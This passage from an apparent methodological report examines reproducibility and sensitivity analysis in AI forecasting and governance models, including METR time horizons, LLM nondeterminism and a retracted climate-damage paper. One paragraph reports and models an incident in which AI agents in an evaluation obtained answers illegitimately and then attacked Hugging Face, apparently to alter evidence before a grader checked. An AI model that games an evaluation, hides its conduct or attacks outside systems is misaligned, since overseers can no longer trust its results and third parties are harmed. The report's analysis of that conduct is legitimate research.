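The defence is weaker for their claim that filtering out forbidden messages is not enough. The governed condition had a higher ethical score than the naive one, but the uncorrected p-value was 0.22, which corresponds to scoring higher in 19 of the 25 possible pairings of runs and could easily be luck. The evidence is better for autonomy alone, where the two intervals are far apart. But the model defines autonomy as 1 minus a multiple of the agents' exposure to messages, weighted by how easily each agent is swayed, and the governed condition directly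 cuts exposure. Running more seeds would measure the gap in autonomy more precisely, but it wouldn't test whether the definition is sensible.

### Why hosted models can't be replayed exactly

The seeds in this simulation also don't control everything. The messages come from Llama 3.3, a language model that de Curtò and de Zarzà accessed through a hosting company. A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one. De Curtò and de Zarzà used 0.25, so some randomness remained on the company's servers, which the seeds in their own program didn't control.

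*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) points out that runs with a temperature of zero and a fixed seed can still give different outputs, although researchers commonly assume these settings prevent this.

The main reason is other people's traffic. A server handles many requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is. The chip's routines split up long sums differently for different batch sizes, which changes the rounding, as with 100 + 0.4 + 0.4. *LLM-42* (2026) traces how these small rounding differences build up through the model until they change a token. If two candidates have probabilities of 0.3001 and 0.3000, a tiny shift can swap them, and the rest of the reply then continues from a different word.

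Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, argued in September 2025 that nearly all hosted models are inconsistent primarily because their load varies (quoted in Willison, 2025). It said that an older explanation, that processors finish in an unpredictable order, was not the core of the problem. According to *DiFR* (2025), results can also vary in models that send each token to a few specialised parts, called experts, because the choice of expert can depend on what else is in the batch.

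Using more digits in the calculations makes such differences smaller, but *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) warns that this doesn't guarantee identical results. Thinking Machines Lab instead wrote routines that add in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), these routines gave identical outputs in 1,000 runs of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, but reduced the server's throughput by about 61.5%. *LLM-42* proposes a method that slows the server less. It generates text at normal speed, checks it only for requests that need identical results, and goes back to redo it only when the check fails.

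These remedies help whoever controls the server, but usually not someone who rents access to a model. A researcher who downloads an open model such as Llama can keep the software and the chip fixed and get replies that others with the same setup can reproduce.

The company may also change or withdraw the model behind a name. Joshi (2026), in *Replication Without Persistence in Hosted LLMs*, stresses that such a name refers to a service, not a fixed object. Joshi had models play a chess variant with a hidden royal piece and estimate where it was. With the original test setup and new games, one Google model's error was 0.053 higher than that of a player who considers every piece equally likely. Joshi then ran the old setup and a rebuilt one on the same day, under the same model name, and this difference was 0.043 smaller with the rebuilt one. The two setups differed in six ways, so the experiment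 can't show which change was responsible. Still, a checker who gets a different result from a hosted model shouldn't immediately assume that the company changed the model, because the checker's own setup may be the cause.

### What saved responses can replace

Authors can avoid much of this problem by saving all the model's replies. Another person can then feed the saved replies into the program and replay the steps that depend on them, even if the model no longer exists.

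Reusing saved replies works only while the requests to the language model stay the same. In de Curtò and de Zarzà's simulation, each request describes the current state of the agents. If a checker changes one parameter, the agents behave differently, the next request changes, and the file has no reply to it. Saved replies also don't show what else the model might have written, unless the authors sent each request several times.

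Checking a file cannot prove that its contents are complete and truthful either. Hu and colleagues' system caught all 144 attempts to tamper with the structure of its saved records, but it assumes that the software that made the records is trustworthy. Its simple word-matching test also accepted all 16 unsupported claims designed to pass it, so an intact record can still contain such claims.

Zhang, Parra and colleagues (2026) reran all 700 scripts from their own study, *CausalVerify*, in which seven language models each wrote programs to estimate causes and effects in 100 artificial datasets. In a fresh copy of the project, the same 426 scripts ran as before, and 425 of them produced the same estimate. The other estimate differed by 1.3% because the script used random numbers without setting a seed, but it still got the same verdict.

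This is close to the best result a replay can give, but 66 of those 426 scripts had failed the benchmark's correctness test. Forty gave an estimate too far from the reference value, and 26 gave no usable estimate.

The rerun also skipped two steps that used language models. Zhang and colleagues did not regenerate the scripts with the seven models, because the model names are aliases that would not return the same text, and companies have since retired two of the models in the wider study. They also reused the saved results from another language model, which had extracted the estimate from each script's output. In a separate check, a person agreed with the resulting pass or fail in 39 of 44 cases. The count of 66 failures could therefore be wrong by a few, and replaying the scripts would not reveal the error.

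A single command checks the digital fingerprints of the saved files, then recalculates every number printed in the paper and stops with an error if any differs. The random resampling behind the confidence intervals uses recorded seeds, so the intervals match too. Zhang and colleagues disclose that three counts from an audit exist only in a summary, because nobody archived the worksheet.

### A command for every table

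A reader who doubts a single figure needs to know which part of the code made it, even if one command runs everything. *Mean Field Games as a Tool for AI Safety* (Graber, 2026) gives this information for its model of a real incident. In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents in an OpenAI evaluation coordinated on an improvised message board, and 684 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Graber models their decision whether to attack as a mean field game, in which each of many interchangeable players responds to the crowd as a whole. In the model, the agents already have correct answers but obtained them illegitimately. They attack only if they believe strongly enough that the grader will check how they got the answers, because an attack might let them alter the evidence.

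The code is in a public repository, with a permanent copy in the research archive Zenodo. A guide in the archive lists the command that produces each table and figure. The archive also holds the processed data on when agents arrived and left, which is useful because the original data are in a file on METR's website that could change.

Most of these calculations involve no random draws, so there is no seed to match, but a rerun can still go wrong. The program starts with an assumed number of agents attacking at each moment, works out each agent's best response, and repeats with the new total until the assumed and calculated totals match. Graber warns that each repeat must move the assumed total only part of the way towards the new one. Without this damping, the program worked on smooth artificial data, but on the real arrival times it alternated between two answers for about a third of the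 parameter settings.

Graber independently checked one version of the solver with a simulation of 400,000 random paths, which agreed with the solver's values at three test points to within 0.43, 0.05 and 0.16 standard errors. This is strong evidence that the program solves its equations correctly, at least at those points, but it doesn't show that the equations describe the agents. Graber's first model, with five adjustable parameters, fitted the course of the attack worse than a plain S-shaped curve with three.

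## How far does the result depend on the assumptions?

A replay leaves the model's assumptions unchanged, so testing how much a headline claim depends on them means changing them and running the model again. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, distinguish two reasons for doing this. Uncertainty analysis measures how widely the result spreads when the uncertain inputs vary. Sensitivity analysis, in the strict sense, traces that spread back to particular inputs to show which ones deserve more research. Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" for both.

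### One input at a time

The simplest method is to run the model with every input at its best estimate, then change one input at a time to a low and then a high value, keeping the others at their best estimates. Ten inputs take 21 runs, and each change in the result has an obvious cause. But this method can't show what happens when two inputs change together.

The race model is a good place to see the problem. With the example values used earlier and no detection, the middle range of risk in which regulation helps runs from 0.338 to 0.775, so it is 0.437 wide. The exact formulas in the supplement by Han and colleagues also give the range for faster unsafe developers and for longer races:

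| Speed of unsafe developers (s) | Rounds (W) | Safety better for all above | Always-safe selected above | Width of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 100 | 0.338 | 0.775 | 0.437 |
| 3 | 100 | 0.664 | 0.888 | 0.223 |
| 1.5 | 10,000 | 0.455 | 0.684 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 10,000 | 0.571 | 0.842 | 0.271 |

The higher speed alone narrows the range by 0.214, and the longer race alone narrows it by 0.208. With both changes together, the model gives a width of 0.271. Someone who had tested only one input at a time would probably add the two effects and predict a width of 0.016 (from unrounded figures). The model's range is about 17 times as wide as that prediction, which would leave a regulator almost nothing to fix in a long race with fast unsafe developers.

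The prediction fails because speed works differently in long races. In a short race, the prize outweighs other income, and higher speed sharply raises the lower threshold because reckless racing is worthwhile even at a fairly high risk. In a long race, the prize is worth little per round. Most income comes from the market, where two equally fast developers share the same amount whatever their speed. Higher speed then raises the lower threshold by only 0.117 and the upper one by 0.158, so the range widens instead of narrowing, which no test at 100 rounds could have shown.

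Adding up separate effects can even reverse the advice. With a 50% chance of detection per round, the width is 0.435 at the baseline, 0.221 at the higher speed, and zero in the longer race, where both thresholds are exactly one third. Adding the two effects to the baseline gives −0.214. A negative width would mean that the thresholds have swapped places and developers are too cautious, so the government should encourage them to take risks. Calculating both changes together gives +0.100, which means that developers are still too reckless.

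In each of their main charts, Han and colleagues vary the disaster risk together with speed, race length or detection, which is better than varying one input at a time. But none of these charts varies speed and race length together, which is the combination that matters here.

Saltelli and colleagues give a geometric reason to expect such surprises. Three inputs can be drawn as the three directions of a cube, with the best guesses at its centre. Moving one input at a time reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, where several inputs are extreme together. All the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits in the cube, which fills about half the volume. With ten inputs, the equivalent sphere fills only 0.25%. This doesn't matter if the model is linear, meaning that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others, but only 7% of the models in their survey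 were clearly linear.

For that survey, Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 2012 to 2017. The "so many" in the title is more accurate than "most" would be, because their summary puts one-at-a-time methods at 42% of the sensitivity analyses. A reader can recompute that figure from their table by field (215 of 512 entries), but the table counts a paper once for each field it belongs to. The text also gives 34% for one-at-a-time methods and 41% for joint ones, with the rest unclear, which would make the one-at-a-time share 45% if the unclear cases are excluded. An earlier study had found that a majority used one-at-a-time methods. Saltelli and colleagues expect ordinary papers to do no better than these highly cited ones.

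Modellers may change only one input at a time because the results are easy to explain and because models tend to crash in joint runs, where many inputs change at once. Those crashes also make joint runs good at finding bugs. A less respectable reason is that an honest joint run may produce a range too wide to be useful to whoever commissioned the model.

### Dividing up the variance

When all the inputs vary together, the checker needs some other way to tell which ones matter. A common choice is to calculate variance shares, or Sobol indices. The variance of a result is its average squared distance from the mean, and the first-order share of an input xᵢ is

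Sᵢ = V(E(y | xᵢ)) / V(y)

Here y is the result, V is the variance, and E(y | xᵢ) is the average result when xᵢ has a given value and everything else varies. The share is the fraction by which we would expect the variance to fall if we learned the true value of xᵢ.

Suppose the four rows of the table above are equally likely. The widths then have a mean of 0.290 and a variance of 0.00754. The average width is 0.334 at the lower speed and 0.247 at the higher one, and these two averages have a variance of 0.00187. Speed therefore accounts for 0.00187/0.00754, or 25%, of the total variance. The same calculation gives 21% for race length. The remaining 54% comes from the interaction between speed and race length, which a one-at-a-time test misses.

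For a larger model, the computer draws thousands of random combinations of inputs and runs the model on each. To estimate one input's share of the variance in the result, the checker sorts the runs by that input, divides them into groups, averages the result within each group, and compares the variance of these averages with the total variance. A forecaster who has already run a Monte Carlo simulation can do this from the saved runs with almost no extra work.

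The shares depend heavily on which inputs vary and how far:

| What varies | Speed | Race length | Detection | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 1.5 or 3; 100 or 10,000 rounds | 25% | 21% | fixed | 54% |
| Speed 1.5 or 1.6; 100 or 10,000 rounds | 0% | 99% | fixed | 1% |
| Speed 1.5 or 3; 100 or 10,000 rounds; detection 0 or 50% | 7% | 41% | 13% | 39% |

A modeller who was confident that cutting corners makes developers between 50% and 60% faster would conclude that speed hardly matters, but this would be true only within that narrow range, not of the model in general. The published share of the variation in results that is due to an assumption is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the ranges the modeller used.

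An input that never varies gets a share of zero, however much it affects the result. titotal considered the reduction per doubling one of the most influential parameters in the original AI 2027 simulation, which fixed it at 10%. Without the research speed-up, halving it to 5% would delay a horizon of ten working years by 14 months. When Lifland later added uncertainty around the 10%, the median moved by only a month. This doesn't show that the parameter is unimportant, because spreading an input roughly evenly around its old value often widens the forecast on both sides while barely changing the median.

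### Twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6

METR's time horizons depend on choices about what shape of curve to use, which tasks to include and how to measure task lengths. METR tested many of these choices in March 2026, after finding the fitting mistake mentioned earlier.

The program was supposed to find the horizon and slope that make an AI model's passes and failures most likely. Instead, it maximised

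10 × log-likelihood − β²

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that the curve gives to the observed results, and β is the slope. The second term penalizes steep curves. Statisticians sometimes add such a penalty on purpose to keep estimates from becoming extreme, but here it made every curve a little too flat.

A flatter curve can raise a horizon considerably. Suppose the data show only that an AI model passes 80% of one-hour tasks. The curve then falls to 50% at 5.7 hours if the slope is 0.8, and at 10.1 hours if the slope is 0.6. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20%. The penalty had tended to lower the 50% horizons of weak AI models, and had generally lowered the 80% horizons of both weak and strong models.

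METR then tried other reasonable choices, mostly on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. This AI model had the longest horizon at the time, so it was closest to the upper end of the task set, where few tasks constrain the curve.

| Change to the analysis | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (after removing the penalty) | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | 9 h |
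| Use one slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correct for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Leave out public tasks | 7 h 11 min |
| Leave out public tasks and correct for noise | 5 h 20 min |

Surprisingly, better results on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon. The curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a failure there has a large effect on the fit. If the curve gives a task a 99.9% chance of success and the AI model fails it, the likelihood of the data shrinks by a factor of 1,000. With a flatter curve that gives 95%, it shrinks by a factor of only 20. The program therefore flattens the whole curve to fit a few failures on short tasks, which lengthens the 50% horizon. When those failures were removed, the 50% horizon fell by a quarter, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

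METR also fitted 11 alternatives to the original curve. Some never predict more than 99.5% success, some give failures on easy tasks a higher probability, and others average the results of tasks of similar length. For Claude Opus 4.6, the reasonable alternatives gave estimates that differed by a factor of about 1.5 for the 50% horizon and 2 for the 80% horizon. To compare the curves, METR left out one family of similar tasks at a time and tried to predict its results from the rest. A logistic curve with the same slope for all AI models did best, which suggests that the published method estimates more than the data can support.

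About 15% of the tasks (34 of 228) are public, so an AI company could in principle train on them. Leaving them out changed most AI models' 50% horizons by no more than 5 to 10%, but it cut Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a set of research tasks that AI 2027 also used. The five RE-Bench tasks are all public, and Claude Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor on four of them.

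Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorised solutions in simple checks. Claude Opus 4.6 also does well at this kind of optimisation work in other tests. METR concludes that the drop probably shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate. That seems plausible, though leaving tasks out can't by itself distinguish real skill from training on the test. Under either explanation, the estimated horizon is not very robust, because it falls by almost five hours when 34 tasks are removed.

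METR is least certain about the noise in task lengths. It estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of about 3 of a task's true length. For tasks whose length a researcher estimated without a timing, the factor is 4. Many of the tasks listed as the longest are probably shorter than listed, which inflates the horizons of the best AI models. Capping all lengths at eight hours lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10 to 15%.

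The larger correction in the table comes from a method called SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate). METR added extra noise to the task lengths, measured how much the horizon rose, and extended that relationship backwards to estimate the horizon with no noise. The estimate is rough, because when METR added about as much noise as the data probably already contain, the effect on the horizon ranged from nothing to an increase of 150%.

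These results also show that in real data, as in the race model, the combined effect of two changes can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Leaving out public tasks lowers the estimate by 4 hours 48 minutes, and correcting for noise lowers it by 4 hours 21 minutes. Subtracting both would leave 2 hours 50 minutes, but METR gets 5 hours 20 minutes when it makes both changes together.

Despite all this, METR finds that reasonable choices generally keep the horizon inside its published confidence interval. This is mainly because the intervals are so wide, often a factor of two in each direction. METR builds them by resampling families of tasks, then tasks, then attempts, so they already reflect the luck of which tasks are in the set. A factor of two around 12 hours is 6 to 24 hours, which covers every single change in the table but not the last combination. (For recent AI models the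 actual intervals tend to be wider than that.)

Being inside the interval is only partly reassuring, because most of the changes METR tried lower the 50% horizon, and errors mostly in the same direction don't average out. Someone who wanted a single number for Claude Opus 4.6 might reasonably say eight hours instead of twelve.

The trend is less sensitive to the assumptions than any single time horizon is. GPT-4, with a horizon of 3.5 minutes, came out about 35 months before Claude Opus 4.6. If the later model's horizon is 11 hours 59 minutes, the horizon doubled every 4.5 months, and if it is 7 hours 11 minutes, every 5.0 months. Cutting the latest horizon by 40% hardly changes the doubling time because horizons have grown two-hundredfold. Nine months after its first paper on time horizons, METR published a similar argument in a note by one of that paper's main authors. He had no idea whether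 the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 3.5 or 6.5 hours, but stood by the long-run slope. He also passed on a colleague's warning that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could distort the apparent acceleration of progress in 2025.

### Curves that agree about the past

A well-measured trend still has to continue somehow beyond the data, and the fit to past results often can't show how. An example is titotal's pair of curves, the superexponential one with its 8.38% reduction per doubling and a rival that never reaches infinity. The rival's parameters, 2.17 and 0.1, fit that description if the number of doublings after t years is 2.17t + 0.1t². On that reading, the 80% horizons are roughly as follows:

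| Years from the start | Each doubling 8.38% shorter | 2.17t + 0.1t² doublings |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 4.0 seconds | 4.2 seconds |
| −2 | 33 seconds | 37 seconds |
| 0 | 9.5 minutes | 9.5 minutes |
| 1 | 66 minutes | 46 minutes |
| 2 | 15 hours | 4 hours |
| 3 | 680 hours | 27 hours |
| 4 | 1.6 million hours | 200 hours |
| 5 | infinite since year 4.6 | 1,650 hours |

New results will eventually distinguish the two curves, but not quickly. After one year they differ by a factor of 1.4, while the choice of success curve alone can change a recent AI model's 80% horizon by a factor of two. People who need the forecast may have to act before the difference is obvious.

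A Bayesian reanalysis of METR's enlarged dataset, with AI models up to December 2025, used more elaborate statistics and found the same problem. A Bayesian analysis starts with a probability distribution for each unknown and updates it with the data. The reanalysis compared four growth curves: one exponential, two faster than exponential and one that levels off. All four predicted passes and failures about equally well, with an average squared error of 0.067. But the curve that levels off almost never reaches a horizon of one month, while the others are certain to reach it eventually. The forecast therefore depends largely on how likely one thought each curve was before seeing the data.

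The reanalysis also gave each task its own difficulty, because tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI. One standard deviation of this extra difficulty was equivalent to making a task 4.7 times as long. An "80% horizon" can therefore mean the task length at which a model has an 80% chance on the typical task, or the length at which its average success rate is 80%. If a model's chances on three one-hour tasks are 98%, 80% and 20%, it has an 80% chance on the typical task but an average success rate of only 66%. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first definition gave a horizon of 21 minutes and the second gave 0.8 minutes, while METR had reported about 15.

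The 0.8 may be too low. A statistician who works with METR built another Bayesian model, which separated the tasks people had completed from those whose length someone had only estimated. It also used average success, but its 80% horizons for the best recent AI models were about twice METR's.

Even a 26-fold disagreement about the level of the curve has a modest effect on dates. If we weight the two faster growth curves equally and require an 80% horizon of 125 years, the average date is June 2030 with one definition and April 2031 with the other. Changing the definition moves the whole curve up or down, which changes the date only a little when the curve is steep. Changing the shape of the curve matters much more. METR points out in its note that, in the AI Futures Project's newer model, the parameter that controls how quickly doublings get easier can move the arrival of the first automated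 coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

Some curves may still be more believable than others. People can debate arguments about mechanism, such as Lifland's for an eventually infinite horizon, on their merits. But a forecaster who chooses a curve for such a reason should not also count its good fit as evidence, because rival curves fit just as well.

### Leaving out one country

Another test is to leave out one group of data at a time and recalculate the result. The size of the change shows how much the result depends on that group. The test requires no new data and no theory about where an error might be, and it exposed a serious mistake in a prominent paper on climate policy.

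In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in Nature. They estimated from past data how changes in temperature and rainfall affect regional economic growth, then projected the damage forward. They predicted that climate change would reduce world income by 19% within 26 years, costing $38 trillion a year by 2049. By 2100 the loss would reach 62%, roughly three times similar earlier estimates. According to EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*, a network of central banks and financial supervisors based an update of its climate scenarios on the paper.

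*Data anomalies and the economic commitment of climate change* (Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang, 2025) traced much of the estimate to one country, Uzbekistan. According to The Daily Herald, the researchers removed one country at a time, and removing countries other than Uzbekistan changed the projection only slightly. Without Uzbekistan, the projected loss fell from 62% to 23% in 2100 and from 19% to 6% in 2050, The Daily Climate reports.

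The data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures quoted in Fergana's *Errors in Data on Uzbekistan Skewed Global Climate Damage Forecasts* put the country's growth over the past 40 years between −0.2% and 7.7%. Printing the smallest and largest values in the growth column would have shown that the data needed checking.

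A small country can have so much influence because the usual way of fitting such a model squares the errors. An error of 90 percentage points in one region counts as much as errors of 5 points in 324 regions. If the false collapse coincides with unusual weather, it distorts the model's estimate of how weather affects growth.

Christof Schötz, who works at the Technical University of Munich and at PIK itself, raised a different objection. Schötz (2025), in *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, argues that Kotz and his colleagues underestimated their uncertainty because they treated regions as more independent than they are. If a recession hits all the regions of a country together, ten regions don't provide ten separate pieces of evidence. For n observations that each have a correlation of r with every other, the equivalent number of independent ones is

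n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten regions with a correlation of 0.5 are worth only 1.8 independent ones, and the true standard error is 2.3 times the one that ignores the correlation. An effect that seemed to be three standard errors from zero would be only 1.3 away, too close to rule out chance. Schötz concluded that the paper's results were not statistically significant after a proper correction. Removing one country at a time would not have revealed this, because the estimate can stay where it is while its interval grows. (METR resamples whole families of tasks for the same reason.)

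Kotz and his colleagues broadly agreed with both criticisms and corrected the data and the method. In the revised analysis, the loss after 26 years is 17% instead of 19%, with a wider range. Nature considered the changes too large for a correction, and Kotz and his colleagues retracted the paper on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) says they will submit a new version for peer review, and that damage by mid-century still outweighs the cost of preventing it. Schötz told Retraction Watch (2025) that the revision still ignores strong correlations between distant regions in the same economic zone. Kotz and his colleagues replied that such correlations weaken with distance.

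The estimate falls to 6% without Uzbekistan, which shows that the result depends on that country's data, not that 6% is correct. Faulty data should be corrected, and Kotz and his colleagues say they have done this. But they changed the method at the same time, and the estimate is now back at 17%. To find out why, a reader would need the results for the corrected data with the old method and the old data with the new method, as in the two-by-two table for the race model.

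The test can also miss similar errors in two countries' data, because removing either country leaves the other's error in place and the result may barely change. A checker can remove pairs of countries or whole continents, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The number of combinations of modelling choices grows quickly too. Running every defensible combination, which researchers call a multiverse analysis, was rarely practical before AI agents could do the work.

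### What no range of inputs can reveal

Varying a model's inputs, such as the speed or the race length, doesn't show how the result depends on options that the model leaves out. For instance, in long races with fast unsafe developers, the range is 0.271 wide if developers must choose between always being safe and never being safe. If they can also choose conditional safety, which means copying the rival's last move, the upper threshold drops from 0.842 to 0.588 and the range shrinks to 0.017.

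The result also depends on the number of developers. Han and colleagues put the upper threshold at 0.94 for five teams in a short race, so regulation would help across most levels of risk.

More importantly, the model defines welfare as the developers' average payoff. The supplement extends the harm from a disaster to rivals in the race, but not to the public. Suppose each disaster also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth. In a short race, unsafe development would then be worse for society at any risk above about 0.115, instead of 0.338. The developers would behave exactly as before, since they wouldn't bear the extra harm, but the case for regulation would begin at about a third of the risk. To find this result, someone has to think of adding a new term to the equation.

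Time horizons depend heavily on the kind of task. METR's note reports that horizons for visual computer work are 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, a far larger difference than any choice of curve produced. The tasks are also self-contained, whereas most human projects that last for months involve other people. Refitting the same results can't show how an AI model would do on untested work. If 2% of the tasks were broken, so that no AI model could pass them, every model's measured 99% horizon could be zero, however capable the model was.

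The ranges are also assumptions. Saltelli and colleagues cite the economist Edward Leamer's warning that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output looks presentable. An input range of 1.5 to 1.6 looks as respectable in a table as one of 1.5 to 3. A checker therefore has to ask where each range came from, and whether the modeller chose it before or after seeing the results.

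## When is a number new evidence rather than a repeated claim?

Readers often learn of a model's result from a policy brief that says other work "has confirmed" it. Authors use that phrase for four different things: a past result whose records are lost, a table reprinted from saved values, a rerun of the old code on the old data, and a test on new data.

One benchmark project has examples of all but the last. *StrictPRMBench* (Zheng, 2026) revises an earlier version of a benchmark for software that picks the best of 32 AI-written solutions to a maths problem. A scoring model grades each step of a solution, and a rule combines the grades. Grades of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9 multiply to 0.454, and deleting the third step raises the product to 0.648, so multiplying the grades can reward a solution for leaving out a step.

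The earlier version summarised runs with 20 random seeds, but the archive doesn't contain the results for individual questions and seeds. That summary is now a historical assertion, meaning a statement that someone once obtained a result, without the records needed to obtain it again. The project's "reproduce_table1" script only prints a file of saved results, so running it doesn't check whether they are correct.

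Zheng also recalculated one set of results from the stored scores of individual solutions. The estimates matched exactly, but the original confidence intervals did not account for repeated questions, and the corrected ones are 1.3 to 1.9 times as wide. This is new evidence because it comes from a fresh calculation whose inputs and steps others can inspect. However, it is evidence only about the calculation, because Zheng did not test the software on new maths problems.

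Suppose a paper's data, if analysed correctly, would justify 80% confidence in its claim, and that without the paper you would be at 50%. If you think there is a 10% chance that the analysis is worthless, your confidence should be 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 50% = 77%. A replay that removed all doubt about the analysis would raise it to 80%, and more replays would leave it there because they use the same data. A real replay removes only part of the doubt, since it repeats any mistake in the code. If the check instead shows that the analysis is worthless, your confidence falls to 50%, so a failed check can change your confidence much more than a successful one.

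Recalculating old data can change what people believe about the world, as it did with Reinhart and Rogoff's debt figures, but it does so by showing what the existing data already implied.

### Keeping a record of claims

An auditor who checks more than a handful of numbers needs a list of them. Each entry should give the claim's exact wording, its source and date, the inputs it depends on, its current status and whatever replaced it. The exact wording matters because a paraphrase can change the claim. "A 55% chance by the end of 2027" easily becomes "they predicted 2027", and then nobody can say whether a correction to 30% refuted it.

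Here are five entries from cases in this report, with the wording shortened:

| Claim | Source and date | Inputs | Status | Replaced by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation of a short AI race helps only at middling risk | Han and colleagues, 2019 | Payoff rules in the paper | Supported, within the model | — |
| Growth averages −0.1% when debt exceeds 90% of GDP | Reinhart and Rogoff, 2010 | Their spreadsheet | Corrected | 2.2% (2013) |
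| Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of 289 minutes | METR, December 2025 | 170 tasks | Superseded | 320 minutes on 228 tasks (January 2026), before METR's March fix |
| Climate change cuts world income by 19% within 26 years | Kotz and colleagues, April 2024 | Regional growth and weather data | Withdrawn | Nothing yet; the revised 17% needs peer review |
| Summary of runs with 20 seeds | Earlier version of *StrictPRMBench* | Missing | Cannot be checked | — |

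"Corrected" means the number was wrong given its own inputs. "Superseded" means a better calculation has replaced a number that may have been right for its inputs. A claim isn't false just because nobody can check it, and Zheng distinguishes missing evidence from evidence that a result is wrong.

Several 2026 audits of technical papers kept records of this sort. Their method also works for governance models because it does not depend on the subject.

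*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) has the largest record, with 310 permanently numbered entries. It covers Singh's rebuild of a neural network that predicts how a four-legged robot will move. Singh marks 24 of the entries "superseded", which means the claim turned out to be wrong. A superseded entry stays in the list and points to its replacement, so a reader who finds the claim in an old draft can look up what happened to it.

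The share of 24 out of 310, or 8%, depends on how finely someone divides the work into claims, and it leaves out errors that nobody has found, so it would be a mistake to read it as an error rate. Singh also reports withdrawing nine numbered claims across the whole project. In one of the mistakes, a program that checked reproducibility counted files that came with a fresh copy of the project as files it had regenerated, which overstated its success 50-fold.

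Zheng's record also includes claims whose evidence is missing. The earlier version reported a significant result for a larger scoring model on 600 questions from two benchmarks. The archive has only 143 usable questions from one benchmark, and on those the p-value is 0.125, so Zheng withdrew the larger claim and kept the smaller result as an inconclusive pilot. Several other tables had no complete derivation in the archive, and Zheng stopped relying on them. The main finding still held. Deleting a step changed the chosen solution more often under multiplication than under the geometric mean, with all seven scoring models and on both benchmarks.

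In the radiology case, it was possible to repair the calculation but not the experiment. Kozłowski (2026), in *Forensic Reproducibility Audit of a Radiology Vision-Language Model Benchmark*, re-examined a pilot study in which AI models from five families wrote reports on 30 chest X-ray studies, using two prompts. The pilot's analysis had removed missing results separately for each condition and then paired the remaining results by position. If one condition lacks a result for patient 3, its result for patient 4 is compared with another condition's result for patient 3, and every later pair is mismatched too.

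When Kozłowski matched the results correctly, the differences between conditions became stronger, and the number of significant comparisons, after correcting for multiple tests, rose from 18 to 20 out of 45. But all 60 calls to Claude, half labelled prompt A and half prompt B, had used a third prompt. The models had also received four X-rays with black and white reversed. Kozłowski therefore withdrew the claims about performance and the effect of prompts, although the numbers in the corrected table could be reproduced.

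Kozłowski's rule for what can be repaired is useful well beyond radiology. An arithmetic error can be corrected if the inputs are still available. A faulty measurement can sometimes be described, as long as nobody claims more for it than it measured. But if the experiment in the paper never took place, no reanalysis can produce its result. An example in AI governance would be a paper that claims to compare two policies when a bug made the simulation run the same policy twice.

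Some numbers don't come from any recorded result. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes software that silences false heart alarms in intensive care. An audit before submission found that three of the four figures in an earlier draft contained values that didn't come from any stored file. One scatter plot showed random draws from a mathematical distribution instead of measurements. A sentence about a "safety guarantee" had been typed into the report template, and the log of the run contradicted it.

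Their reporting code now reads every value from one stored file and stops if a value is missing. Previously, it could fill in a placeholder. A later audit still found that the code had written a corrected table under the wrong caption. Kozłowski found a related problem in the public archive, which still held old results after the manuscript had changed. A record of claims should therefore also list every place each number appears, so that corrections can reach all of them.

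### One estimate that looks like several

Suppose you give a claim even odds, and each independent study that supports it would triple those odds. Three such studies raise the odds to 27 to 1, or 96%. If you instead have three papers that all cite the same study for the claim, the odds should be 3 to 1, or 75%.

People can mistake forecasts of AI progress for independent evidence when the forecasts share data. Lifland and Jurkovic's simpler method extends METR's trend in time horizons, titotal fitted rival curves to METR's results, and the Bayesian reanalysis used METR's enlarged dataset. Someone who cites all three alongside METR as evidence of rapid growth is citing four analyses of measurements from one programme. If METR's estimates of how long the hardest tasks take people are wrong, all four are affected.

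The race model's short formula for the lower threshold appears in the original paper, the paper on voluntary commitments and Han's 2023 overview. All three use the same payoffs, so the later papers repeat the result without testing it.

Records within a single dataset can also repeat each other. Zheng's main comparison has 4,622 records but only 847 distinct questions. Singh at one point counted 3,200 overlapping stretches of simulated walking as independent, though they came from only four independent stretches. In the worst case, this makes the standard error too small by a factor of √(3,200/4), or about 28.

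Zheng also provides the clearest example. The earlier version claimed that three independent experts confirmed a result, but their three answer files were byte-for-byte identical, with the same choices on all 40 cards. The files are therefore evidence of at most one expert. As Zheng notes, this doesn't prove that three experts never took part, but the surviving files can't show that they did.

A checker can trace each citation back to an original measurement or calculation, then count how many different ones there are. Sources that partly overlap are harder to count, but the formula given earlier for correlated regions offers a rough guide. Four estimates with pairwise correlations of 0.9 are worth 4/(1 + 3 × 0.9), or about 1.1 independent estimates.

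### Fitting the past and predicting the future

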